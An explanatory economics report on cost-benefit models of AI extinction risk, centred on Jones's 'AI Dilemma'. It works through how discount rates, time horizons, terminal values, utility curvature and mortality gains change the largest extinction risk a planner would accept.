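# Time Horizons and Terminal Values in Cost-Benefit Models of AI Catastrophe

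## How a cost-benefit model of AI catastrophe values the future

Cost-benefit analysis compares a decision's gains and losses in a single unit. Governments use it for roads, flood defences and clean-air rules, and economists have recently applied it to advanced artificial intelligence, which might make everyone far richer and might also, in the view of many AI researchers, wipe humanity out. These outcomes are hard to compare. Higher living standards arrive year by year, and standard economics has established ways to value them. Extinction takes away every year that would have followed, so the size of the loss depends on how many of those years the modeller counts and how much each is worth.

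### Two branches and a cutoff

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, set out a compact version of the comparison. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford University, and the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* later published the paper as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. An imagined decision-maker, whom economists call the planner, wants total welfare to be as high as possible and has two options. If the planner does without the AI, the economy carries on as before and total welfare is U0. If the planner uses it, everyone dies at once with probability δ. With probability 1 − δ humanity survives, enjoys whatever the AI brings, and has total welfare U_AI. Extinction counts as zero, so the gamble has an expected value of (1 − δ) × U_AI, and the planner takes it when

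(1 − δ) × U_AI > U0.

Dividing by U_AI and rearranging gives δ < 1 − U0/U_AI. The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which the planner still uses the AI:

δ* = 1 − U0/U_AI.

Suppose U0 is 95 and U_AI is 100, in any unit of welfare. The cutoff is then 5%. At a 3% risk the gamble is worth 97 and the planner accepts it; at 8% it is worth 92 and the planner refuses. The cutoff is a threshold to compare with estimates of δ, not a forecast of what AI will do. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

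The set-up leaves out a good deal. Jones notes that spending on safety might lower δ, and that waiting until the risk has fallen might be better than either option. The comparison between those two options applies once the risk can't be reduced further.

Giving extinction a value of zero is mostly a convention. If extinction instead has value D, the cutoff becomes (U_AI − U0)/(U_AI − D), and adding the same constant to all three values does not change it. The cutoff does depend heavily on how much better an ordinary year of life is than death, because that difference is what extinction takes away.

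### What a year of life is worth

Total welfare is a sum of yearly amounts. The amount for one person in one year is flow utility, u(c), where c is consumption, meaning the goods and services that the person uses in that year. Jones uses a form common in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The constant ū raises the value of being alive relative to death. Without it, a γ above 1 would make flow utility negative and death preferable to living. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so flow utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. This limit holds even in a singularity, which in these models means AI-driven growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite in finite time.

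The table gives flow utility at several levels of consumption (own calculation from Jones's formula). Today's average American consumption is set to 1, and ū is chosen so that flow utility today is 6 in every row.

| Curvature γ | Today's consumption | Twice today's | Ten times today's | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.69 | 8.30 | no limit |
| 2 | 6 | 6.50 | 6.90 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.38 | 6.495 | 6.5 |

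Unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life by one sixth at γ = 2 and by one twelfth at γ = 3. In a set of slides on the same subject, Jones (2025) explains that people need more years to enjoy their current living standards, not a fourth flat-screen television. The risk cutoff therefore depends heavily on γ. In Jones's main calibration, the cutoff for an AI that raises growth to 10% a year drops from about 35% with γ close to 1 to 4.9% with γ at 2.

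The figure of 6 comes from the value of a statistical life, or VSL. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for a change that prevents, on average, one death among them, so the VSL is $10 million. This does not put a price on a particular person's life or measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

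Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per remaining year. Annual consumption is roughly $40,000 a person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The general formula for this value is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts dollars into years of consumption. Once the modeller has picked γ, the condition v = 6 at today's consumption determines ū.

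Both dollar inputs have changed since then, but the ratio has changed fairly little. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated since) gives a VSL of $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives consumption per person in 2023 as about $56,000. Spreading the 2023 VSL over 40 years and dividing by that consumption gives 5.9 (own calculation).

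A weakness of these models is that they apply evidence about small risks to much larger ones. According to the EPA, its regulations typically reduce people's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A one-time risk of 5% is far outside that range, so the extrapolation depends on the shape of the utility function.

### Discounting

Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a model discounts wellbeing only because it comes later, so a unit of wellbeing t years from now counts for e^(−ρt) today. According to the UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the standard British discount rate of 3.5% a year has three parts: 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 2% because people in future will probably be richer and will value an extra pound less. The last part applies to sums of money, so the British rate for health leaves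 it out and is 1.5%. A model that adds up utility also leaves it out of the discount rate, because the curvature of u(c) already accounts for it.

Choosing ρ is as much an ethical question as an empirical one. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives a plausible range of 0% to 1%. Small differences in ρ compound over time. At 5%, a rate economists use for money, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now, which few people would accept.

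Population matters too, because the planner in Jones's model adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date. If new people arrive at a birth rate b and die at a mortality rate m, the population grows at b − m. Total flow utility then loses weight at the effective discount rate

r = ρ − b + m.

Births lower r by adding people to later years, and deaths raise it by removing them. Jones's baseline sets ρ − b and m at 1% each, so r is 2% a year.

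Individual death and human extinction affect the discounted value of the future differently. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) sets pure time preference aside to isolate the effect of mortality. A purely selfish person discounts by the sum of the two hazards, since either one ends that person's consumption. A family line that cares about its descendants can make up for deaths with births. If its size stays constant, ordinary mortality drops out of its discount rate and only the yearly chance of human extinction remains, because births cannot make up for extinction.

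### Where the count stops

A horizon, H, is the last year whose welfare a model counts. It can be a date or it can be infinite, and a modeller who stops at a finite one truncates the sum. A toy civilisation shows what is at stake. It yields one unit of welfare every year, with no growth and no risk. A unit in year t counts for e^(−rt), so the civilisation's worth up to the horizon is (1 − e^(−rH))/r, or simply 1/r if the count never ends (own calculation):

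| Effective discount rate r | Counted for 100 years | Counted for 1,000 years | Counted forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 43.2 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 0.1% a year | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |

At a discount rate of 2% a year, a civilisation's value over a thousand years is almost the same as its value over all time, and the first century accounts for most of it. At 0.1%, its value over all time is about ten times its value over the first century.

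A model that stops at a fixed year can still count what comes later. In ordinary project appraisal, a 20-year analysis of a bridge can add one figure at the end for the value of the bridge's remaining life. CBA Builder, a teaching site on cost-benefit analysis, describes two ways to calculate this figure. The analyst can value the benefits that continue past year 20, which works only if the interest rate is higher than the benefits' growth rate. Or the analyst can use a scrap value, which suits a project that ends.

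Models of civilisation also need a terminal value. The continuation value at some date is the total value, seen from that date, of everything that follows if civilisation survives it, and the terminal value is the number the modeller enters at H to stand for it. In the toy civilisation at r = 2%, the continuation value at year 100 is 50, because an endless constant stream has the same value from any starting date. Its present value is 6.8, which added to the 43.2 from the first 100 years gives the full 50. At r = 0.1%, the continuation value at year 100 is 1,000, with a present value of 905. A modeller who enters zero at year 100 therefore omits 6.8 units of present value in the first case and 905 in the second.

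### Why extinction differs from a recession

The choice of discount rate and time horizon matters little for most of what economists study. Suppose the toy civilisation suffers a deep recession that removes a tenth of its welfare for ten years, then recovers completely. The loss is 0.9 units at r = 2% and 1.0 at r = 0.1%, whether the count runs for a century, a millennium or forever (own calculation), because all of the damage falls inside any sensible horizon. If the civilisation ends today instead, the loss is the whole entry in the table, which ranges from 43 units to 1,000 depending on the discount rate and horizon the modeller chooses.

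Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, put this into a formula in his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, which stands on the ministerial website as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Welfare in the lecture is

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt,

where E means the expected value and S_t, the survival term, stands at 1 for as long as there are people and at 0 once there are none. A recession, a war or a pandemic lowers c_t for some years while S_t stays at 1. Extinction switches S_t to 0 and it never switches back, so society loses what Leigh calls its "entire continuation value".

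The survival term also accounts for later dangers. The background hazard, λ, is the yearly chance that civilisation ends from some cause other than the decision under study. If λ is constant, the expected value of S_t is e^(−λt), which has the same form as a discount factor. A planner who expects other catastrophes therefore adds λ to the discount rate. The British discount rate includes a similar allowance for catastrophic risk, although that allowance also covers lesser disruptions.

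A longer time horizon does not necessarily make the planner more cautious about AI. It increases the loss from a catastrophe, but it may also increase the benefits of AI, which could last just as long.

### What the modeller has to choose

A cost-benefit model of AI catastrophe needs a time horizon before it can produce a cutoff. Leigh's and Jones's integrals both run to infinity. A model with a finite horizon must assign a terminal value at that point, and setting it to zero is also a claim about the future.

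The value of the future also depends on whose lives count. Jones's planner counts everyone who will ever be born. In the baseline of his later paper on safety spending, Jones counts only people now alive and sets a separate term for future generations to zero. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the usual framing of the underlying dispute. On a total view, extra happy lives add value, while on a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. Even those who weigh all generations equally disagree about what follows. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) uses standard population models to challenge the inference that the loss of all future generations makes preventing extinction the top priority.

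The modeller must also specify what else might end civilisation. Jones suggests including the other risks in the discount factor and expects little change if they are small. This holds better when r is 2% than when it is 0.1%, because at the lower rate a background hazard of 0.1% would halve the value of an endless future.

The last component is the value of a year in which humanity survives. The survival term is either 1 or 0, but Growiec and Prettner point out that the usual definition of existential risk also includes futures in which a misaligned AI leaves humans alive but permanently without power. The modeler has to assign a value to those years too.

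## Why the length of the future sometimes makes no difference

In the simpler of the two models in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner counts welfare to infinity but would make the same decision if the count stopped after a century or even ten years. The term that measures the length of the future drops out of the algebra, so it doesn't affect the decision. This happens only under narrow conditions, and a modeller who knows them can often tell in advance whether the choice of horizon will matter.

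### A model with one choice

The planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and humanity faces a yearly risk δ of extinction. Here δ is a rate per year of use, whereas in the cutoff formula it is a one-time probability. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c0 to c0·e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

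Jones then removes timing from the problem by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at the moment of decision and that survivors consume the constant amount c = c0·e^(gT) forever after. T therefore measures how intensively the planner uses the AI.

If N people enjoy the same flow utility u(c) forever, total welfare is

N × ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c) dt = (N/ρ) × u(c).

Because u(c) never changes, it comes outside the integral. What remains inside adds up to 1/ρ, the perpetuity factor, which is the value today of one unit a year for ever. Steady population growth would only change the discount rate, so Jones leaves it out. Multiplying by the chance of survival gives expected welfare:

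EU(T) = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0·e^(gT)).

Now suppose humanity has survived so far and the planner considers a little more AI. Each extra year brings a chance δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ × (N/ρ) × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) of utility, so the gain is (N/ρ) × g × c × u′(c). The planner carries on as long as

δ × (N/ρ) × u(c) < g × (N/ρ) × c × u′(c).

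The factor N/ρ multiplies both sides, so it cancels. Dividing what is left by δ × c × u′(c) turns the left-hand side into u(c)/(u′(c) × c), which is v(c), the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The planner stops at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/δ.

The rule does not include the number of people or the discount rate. When γ is at least 1, v(c) rises as people get richer, so growth eventually makes life too valuable to keep risking.

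### What the rule implies

Jones assumes that the AI raises growth to 10% a year, against the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%. He calls the risk figures "completely made up". At 1% the ratio g/δ is 10, so the AI runs until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of today's six:

| Curvature γ | Consumption reached (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
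|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, which requires a 55-fold rise in consumption, or 40 years of growth at 10%. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to reach that level. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 after a 57% rise in consumption.

At a yearly risk of 2% the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature. As the risk rises, the time the planner would run the AI falls gradually from 40 years to none. It reaches zero at a yearly risk of 1.67%, and at 1.5% a planner with γ at 1 would run the AI for a little under seven years (own calculation).

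Whether people would accept the risk depends heavily on how rich they already are. With γ at 2, a person on half the average American's consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept some AI even at a 2% yearly risk, while a person on twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse it at 1% (own calculation). Jones draws the same contrast between poor and rich countries.

### Why the future cancels

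In this model, extinction destroys a constant stream of welfare, and growth increases that stream by some proportion. A longer future increases the loss and the gain by the same factor. The summary from Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series that hosted Jones, describes the intuition as using AI until the marginal value of the lost lives exceeds the growth gain.

The next table shows one person's stream with γ = 1, a 10% growth rate and a 1% yearly risk (own calculation). The last three columns show the chance of survival multiplied by the survivors' flow utility, and then by the value of one unit a year under different ways of counting.

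| Years of AI | Chance of survival | Survivors' flow utility | 100 years at 2% (× 43.2) | Forever at 2% (× 50) | Forever at 0.1% (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 | 259 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 82% | 8 | 283 | 327 | 6,550 |
| 40 | 67% | 10 | 290 | 335 | 6,703 |
| 60 | 55% | 12 | 285 | 329 | 6,586 |

Forty years is best in every column. A constant hazard from other sources doesn't change this either, because it adds to ρ and cancels along with it.

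The size of the stakes still depends on how much of the future the planner counts. Compared with never using the AI, using it for forty years adds 30 units in the century column and 703 in the last one. If switching the AI on also caused a fixed loss of 100 units, that loss would deter a planner who counts a century but hardly matter to one who counts forever at 0.1%. The horizon cancels only when every gain and loss is a share of the same stream.

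### Gains and losses that arrive at different times

The exceptions are easier to see in a one-time gamble. Suppose the AI multiplies consumption by ten at once, consumption is otherwise constant, and γ is 2. Flow utility rises from 6 to 6.9, so the risk cutoff is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13.0%, at every discount rate and horizon. The variations below start from this case, and their figures are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

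If the riches come today but any extinction would come 50 years later, the planner weighs the full stream of gains against only the losses after year 50. With an infinite horizon, the cutoff for acceptable risk becomes 35.5% at an effective discount rate of 2% and 13.7% at 0.1%. If the planner stops counting at year 100, the cutoffs are 48.5% and 26.8%. If the planner stops at year 50, the loss is not counted and any risk is acceptable.

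*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario of this kind, in which background danger builds up over time. The yearly chance of extinction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to it every year. With 10% growth and a constant of proportionality of 0.001, the hazard is 0.5% in year 50 and 1% in year 100, and the paper's formula puts the expected time to extinction at about 125 years. Pure time preference matters again, because a higher ρ reduces the weight of both the distant catastrophe and the distant riches. The choice is close only when γ is around 1 or below. Above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the AI makes the economy grow.

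### Growth that would have happened anyway

In Jones's simple model, all growth comes from the AI, so living standards stay constant if the planner turns it off or never turns it on. This overstates the AI's benefit, since a world without it would probably keep getting richer.

If both branches of the tenfold gamble also include ordinary growth of 2% a year, the AI's advantage fades. This is because people who would have become rich anyway gain less from being rich early, while extinction still eliminates the whole future. The cutoff drops from 13.0% to 6.5% at a discount rate of 2%, and to 0.6% at 0.1%. At 0.1%, counting only the first century raises it to 5.7%. With growth included, whether a risk is tolerable depends mainly on the length of the future.

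Tom Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post for the effective altruism community, extended Jones's model so that the economy grows at 2% a year whenever the AI is off and the extinction risk accrues over the years of use instead of all at once. Spreading out the risk doesn't change the stopping rule by itself. If consumption stayed flat after the shutdown, the planner would still stop at v(c*) = g/δ. The 2% growth does change the answer. In the case it affects most, with AI growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% and γ at 1.01 as a stand-in for 1, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. In some other settings the planner never runs the AI. With γ at 2, for instance, the 4.5 years in Jones's table fall to zero at any discount rate below 7% (own calculation). Houlden finds the effect modest when AI growth is very fast, because a further 2% a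 year is worth little to people who are already very rich.

The algebra for γ = 1 shows where the cancellation fails. Write g0 for ordinary growth. One more year of AI is worth (g − g0)/ρ, the extra growth enjoyed forever. The risk costs δ × (u(c)/ρ + g0/ρ²), because extinction now destroys today's living standard and all the improvement that was on its way. A factor of 1/ρ cancels as before, but one term keeps another, and the stopping rule becomes

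v(c*) = (g − g0)/δ − g0/ρ.

| Discount rate ρ | Years of AI without ordinary growth | Years of AI with 2% ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 15 |
| 2% | 40 | 10 |
| 1% | 40 | 0 |

A planner who discounts at 1% or less gives up the AI entirely, under the same assumptions about growth and danger that led to 40 years of use in the original model.

### A changing death rate

Ordinary mortality is part of the effective discount rate, r, so an AI that cures diseases changes the perpetuity factor on only one side of the comparison. If consumption stays the same and the AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, r falls by half a percentage point. When r falls from 2% to 1.5%, the perpetuity factor rises from 50 to 66.7 and the cutoff is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. When r falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, the cutoff is 83%. Jones's second model combines such mortality gains with continuing growth and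 singularities.

A one-off increase in the number of people has a different effect. Houlden lets the population grow at a rate n only while the AI runs, and the larger population then lasts forever. The rule becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n), which doesn't depend on the discount rate. At g = 10%, δ = 1%, n = 0.5% and γ = 2, the planner runs the AI for 11 years at a total risk of 10%, compared with 4.5 years and 4% without population growth (own calculation). Extra people directly offset extinction risk, and if n exceeds δ, the planner never has a reason to stop. Houlden connects this to a familiar problem with expected-value reasoning, which also recommends repeatedly taking a 50/50 bet between extinction and slightly more than double the total welfare.

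The two branches can also differ in extinction risk. Unlike a constant hazard, one that depends on whether the planner uses the AI does not cancel. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize much of the literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. If some dangerous technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing protective inventions sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety.

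### Safety that improves with waiting

Suppose the tenfold AI carries a 5% risk today and a slightly lower one next year. The planner would rather use it today than never, since 5% is well under 13.0%, but waiting might be better still. Waiting a year gives up one year of the better life, while the reduction in risk protects the whole future. At a discount rate of 2%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.16 percentage points. At 0.1%, a reduction of 0.008 points is enough. The discount rate doesn't affect whether the 5% gamble beats never using the AI, but lowering it from 2% to 0.1% makes the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay twenty times smaller.

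Houlden tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of running the AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. The pause raises welfare only when γ is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The best case adds 3.27% to the value of the future, and where the pause doesn't help, it lowers that value slightly. Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, and he originally concluded that strongly curved utility rules out any pause. That conclusion is unreliable, because in August 2025 he reported that the code behind these results had settled on local optima and that corrected code finds non-zero pauses for some settings.

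His pauses reduce risk at a rate he assumes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats that rate as the central unknown, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. Gan also separates the hazard of operating a model, which accumulates with time, from the hazard of building a stronger one, which accumulates with progress. A pause stops only the hazard from progress. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed has a 75% probability of ending in an irreversible loss of control. A laboratory that does safety research first and then follows the same development path reduces that probability to 8%, under a less favourable assumption about how productive the research is, and gives up 13% of the value of its services to customers over five years. Gan reports the risk and the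 lost services separately and does not convert one into the other, which avoids the need for a time horizon. A planner deciding whether the lower risk justifies the lost services would have to choose a horizon.

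## Counting an infinite future

Most models that weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction count every future year instead of choosing a final one. This keeps the mathematics simple. If consumption, population and the discount factor all change at constant yearly rates, the value of the entire future reduces to a short formula, like the 1/r for the toy civilisation. A modeller who stops in year H has to include H in every formula, and has to choose and justify both H and a terminal value.

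An endless horizon also prevents the planner's choice from changing merely because time has passed, since the planner always has a whole future to lose. A planner who counts welfare only up to a fixed date in 2126 would lose just one year to an extinction in 2125, and would by then accept almost any gamble with an immediate benefit.

The drawback of counting an infinite future is that the sum has to converge, meaning the running total must settle at a finite number as the modeller adds more years. This limits the discount rates a modeller can use, and close to the limit a tiny change in the rate can move the risk cutoff a long way.

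### A model with growth, births and deaths

The simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* packs all the growth into the moment of decision. In the paper's second model, Jones spreads growth over time but still has people face the extinction risk once, at the start. Total welfare is

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) N_t u(c_t) dt,

where the population N_t grows at b − m, consumption per person c_t grows at g, and γ is above 1. To keep the formulas short, set today's population and today's consumption to 1. Flow utility in year t is then

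u(c_t) = ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt)/(γ − 1).

The first term is the ceiling. The second is the distance that people still have to go to reach it, which shrinks at (γ − 1)g a year as they get richer. The planner discounts both terms at the effective rate r = ρ − b + m, so the integral splits into two perpetuities:

U(g, m) = ū/r − [1/(γ − 1)] × 1/(r + (γ − 1)g).

Total welfare equals the value of living at the ceiling forever, minus what people lose by taking time to get there. With γ = 2, ū is 7. At Jones's baseline values of r = 2% and 2% ordinary growth, the first term is 350 and the second is 25, so a future without AI is worth 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the second term falls to 8.3 and the future is worth 341.7. An immediate singularity removes the second term, so the future is worth 350. The cutoffs are therefore 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for a singularity.

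The formula holds only if r is positive, which Jones assumes. If r is zero or negative, each year counts at least as much as the one before, and the total is infinite. Faster growth cannot make the total infinite here, because flow utility has a ceiling.

Jones also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His working paper gives these cutoffs:

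| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises the cutoff by about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by more than twenty. Infinite consumption matters far more when γ is close to 1. For γ at or below 1, the cutoff with infinite consumption is 100%, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls that result "unappealing" and notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1.

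### When the discount rate falls to zero

For a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged, the cutoff simplifies to

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g0/r),

where v is the value of a year of life today and g0 is ordinary growth. The first factor measures how far today's flow utility falls short of the ceiling. With γ at 2 and v at 6 it is one seventh, or 14.3%, and it does not depend on the discount rate. The second factor adjusts for the growth that people would have enjoyed anyway. At r = 2% and g0 = 2% it is one half, which gives the 7.1% in the table. As r falls towards zero, g0/r grows without limit and the cutoff goes to zero.

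The next table shows the gain and the loss separately at γ = 2 (own calculation from Jones's formula). Values are in units of flow utility, of which an average American today has 6 a year.

| Effective discount rate r | Value of the future without AI | Gain from a singularity | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 325 | 25 | 7.1% |
| 1% | 667 | 33 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 6,952 | 48 | 0.68% |
| 0.01% | 69,950 | 49.8 | 0.07% |
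| Towards zero | Grows without limit | Approaches 50 | Approaches zero |

The gain from the singularity is limited because people without AI also approach the ceiling. They start one unit a year below it, and at 2% growth the gap closes by 2% a year, so over all of time they miss out on 1/0.02 = 50 units, or about eight years of life at today's standard. The loss from extinction has no such limit, so when the planner stops discounting, any extinction risk above zero outweighs that gain.

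Jones attributes the result to the infinite future at stake and the finite utility that the singularity delivers. In the formula, the result also depends on ordinary growth continuing. If g0 is zero, the second factor equals 1 at every discount rate and the cutoff stays at 14.3%, because the gain then lasts as long as the loss. If ordinary growth instead continues until people are ten times richer and then stops for good, a world without AI would stay at a flow utility of 6.9, a tenth of a unit below the ceiling of 7. The cutoff at a vanishing discount rate would then be 1 − 6.9/7, or 1.4% (own calculation), so the planner would be very cautious but would still accept some risk.

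Such a slowdown is plausible. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner set growth without AI takeover at 1.75% a year and warn that it may be lower. They cite ageing populations, diminishing returns to research, the cost of cutting carbon emissions, and an OECD forecast of persistently weak growth until 2100.

For the cutoff to fall to zero as the discount rate r does, utility must also have a ceiling. With γ at exactly 1, it has none. Total welfare is then v/r + g/r², and the cutoff for an AI that raises growth from g0 to g_AI is (g_AI − g0)/(g_AI + v × r). For a rise from 2% to 10%, the cutoff is 36% at r = 2%, 75% at r = 0.1%, and 80% as r approaches zero (own calculation). A more patient planner accepts more risk in this case because extra growth keeps adding utility forever. Jones uses a γ of 1.01 as a stand-in for 1, but the two behave differently at very low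 discount rates. With γ at 1.01, utility has a distant ceiling of 106 units a year, against 6 today. The singularity cutoff therefore drops to 79% at r = 0.1% and 31% at r = 0.01%, while the true cutoff at γ = 1 stays at 100% (own calculation).

### When AI also lowers mortality

A lower discount rate has the opposite effect if AI also reduces mortality, because a lower death rate reduces r only in the world with AI. At r = 2%, halving mortality justified a risk of up to 25% when consumption stayed constant. With ordinary growth of 2% in both worlds and γ = 2, the threshold is 25.8% (own calculation).

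Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are in the same units, so fewer of one can offset more of the other. This treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He accepts that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

To see what a longtermist planner would do, he lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. The singularity cutoffs change as follows:

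| Curvature γ | Mortality unchanged, ρ − b = 1% | Mortality unchanged, ρ − b = −0.45% | Mortality halved, ρ − b = 1% | Mortality halved, ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

At γ = 2, the cutoff falls by more than half if mortality stays the same but triples if mortality is halved, in which case the planner accepts a 90% chance of extinction.

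The figure of −0.45% does not come from evidence about births or impatience. Jones chose it to keep everything finite. With AI the death rate is 0.5%, so r is 0.05% when ρ − b is −0.45%. At −0.5% it would be zero and the sum would diverge. The parameter therefore sits just inside the boundary, which is where the cutoff is most sensitive to it. Other choices give quite different results at γ = 2 (own calculation, apart from Jones's own values of 1% and −0.45%):

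| ρ − b | r without AI | r with AI and mortality halved | Cutoff, mortality unchanged | Cutoff, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.25% | 0.75% | 0.25% | 3.9% | 68.0% |
| −0.40% | 0.60% | 0.10% | 3.3% | 83.9% |
| −0.45% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| −0.49% | 0.51% | 0.01% | 2.9% | 98.1% |

A modeller could get any cutoff between 52% and 100% by choosing how close to the boundary to go. The need for convergence determined the parameter, which in turn determined the headline number. The model does show that a permanent cut in mortality is worth more when the planner gives more weight to the future, and this holds in every row.

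The −0.45% figure is also hard to reconcile with a planner who gives all generations equal weight. Such a planner has a ρ of zero, so the birth rate would have to be 0.45% a year. With a death rate of 1%, the population without AI would shrink by 0.55% a year and halve every 126 years (own calculation). In this model, if the population is stable or growing, ρ must be above zero for the total to be finite.

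The model also holds the death rate without AI at 1% forever. Suppose ordinary medical progress would halve it anyway, a century later than AI would. At γ = 2 and ρ − b = 1%, the cutoff for a singularity that halves mortality drops only slightly, from 30.4% to 27.0%. At ρ − b = −0.45%, it drops from 91.2% to 38.7% (own calculation). Most of the 91% therefore comes from assuming that, without AI, mortality would still be at today's level many centuries from now.

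### Births and the fixed-lifespan example

Another objection is that Jones keeps the birth rate constant when mortality falls, so the population grows half a percentage point faster per year with AI, forever. After 1,000 years it would be about 148 times as large as without AI (own calculation). The planner accepts a 91% risk mainly for the sake of those extra people, rather than to lengthen the lives of people who would have existed anyway.

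Jones replies with an example in which population growth does not speed up permanently. N people enter the world each year, each of them lives for a fixed number of years LE, and each has constant flow utility u(c). Once the population has settled at N × LE, expected welfare per year without discounting is

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

Doubling life expectancy doubles W, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. He concludes that the assumption about births matters little, because a planner who doesn't discount the future still tolerates a large risk.

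The example only partly supports that conclusion. The tolerated risk remains large, but it falls from above 90% to 50% because the benefit is now a single doubling of the population instead of growth that compounds forever. The example also avoids the convergence problem, because W is welfare per year in a settled population, not a sum over time. Both worlds last equally long if humanity survives, so the length of the future cancels, as it does in the simple model.

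The journal version, which Jones published in 2024, has a lower figure. According to Houlden's summary, people in the revised model discount the later years of their own lives at an individual rate, and the planner discounts the welfare of later generations at a separate social rate. In Houlden's example, people live 100 years on average and discount their own future by 1% a year. If AI delivers a singularity and doubles their life expectancy, the cutoff is about 25%.

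If AI leaves the number of births unchanged, the calculation is the same as for a fall in r from 2% to 1.5%, because the individual discount rate and the yearly risk of death add up to 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. This gives the 25% (own calculation). The social discount rate drops out because it applies equally to every generation in both worlds. In his 2025 slides, Jones gives the same 25% for γ = 3 and adds that it holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero. With an individual discount rate of zero, the calculation would give 50%, as in the fixed-lifespan example.

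Among planners who give the far future a great deal of weight, one who respects people's impatience about their own lives can justify a 25% risk for an AI that halves mortality. The acceptable risk rises to 50% for one who counts every year of life equally, and to 91% for one who also expects longer lives to produce ever more people. Alexandrie and Eden find a similar effect outside AI. They identify policies with lasting social benefits that, without discounting, are at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

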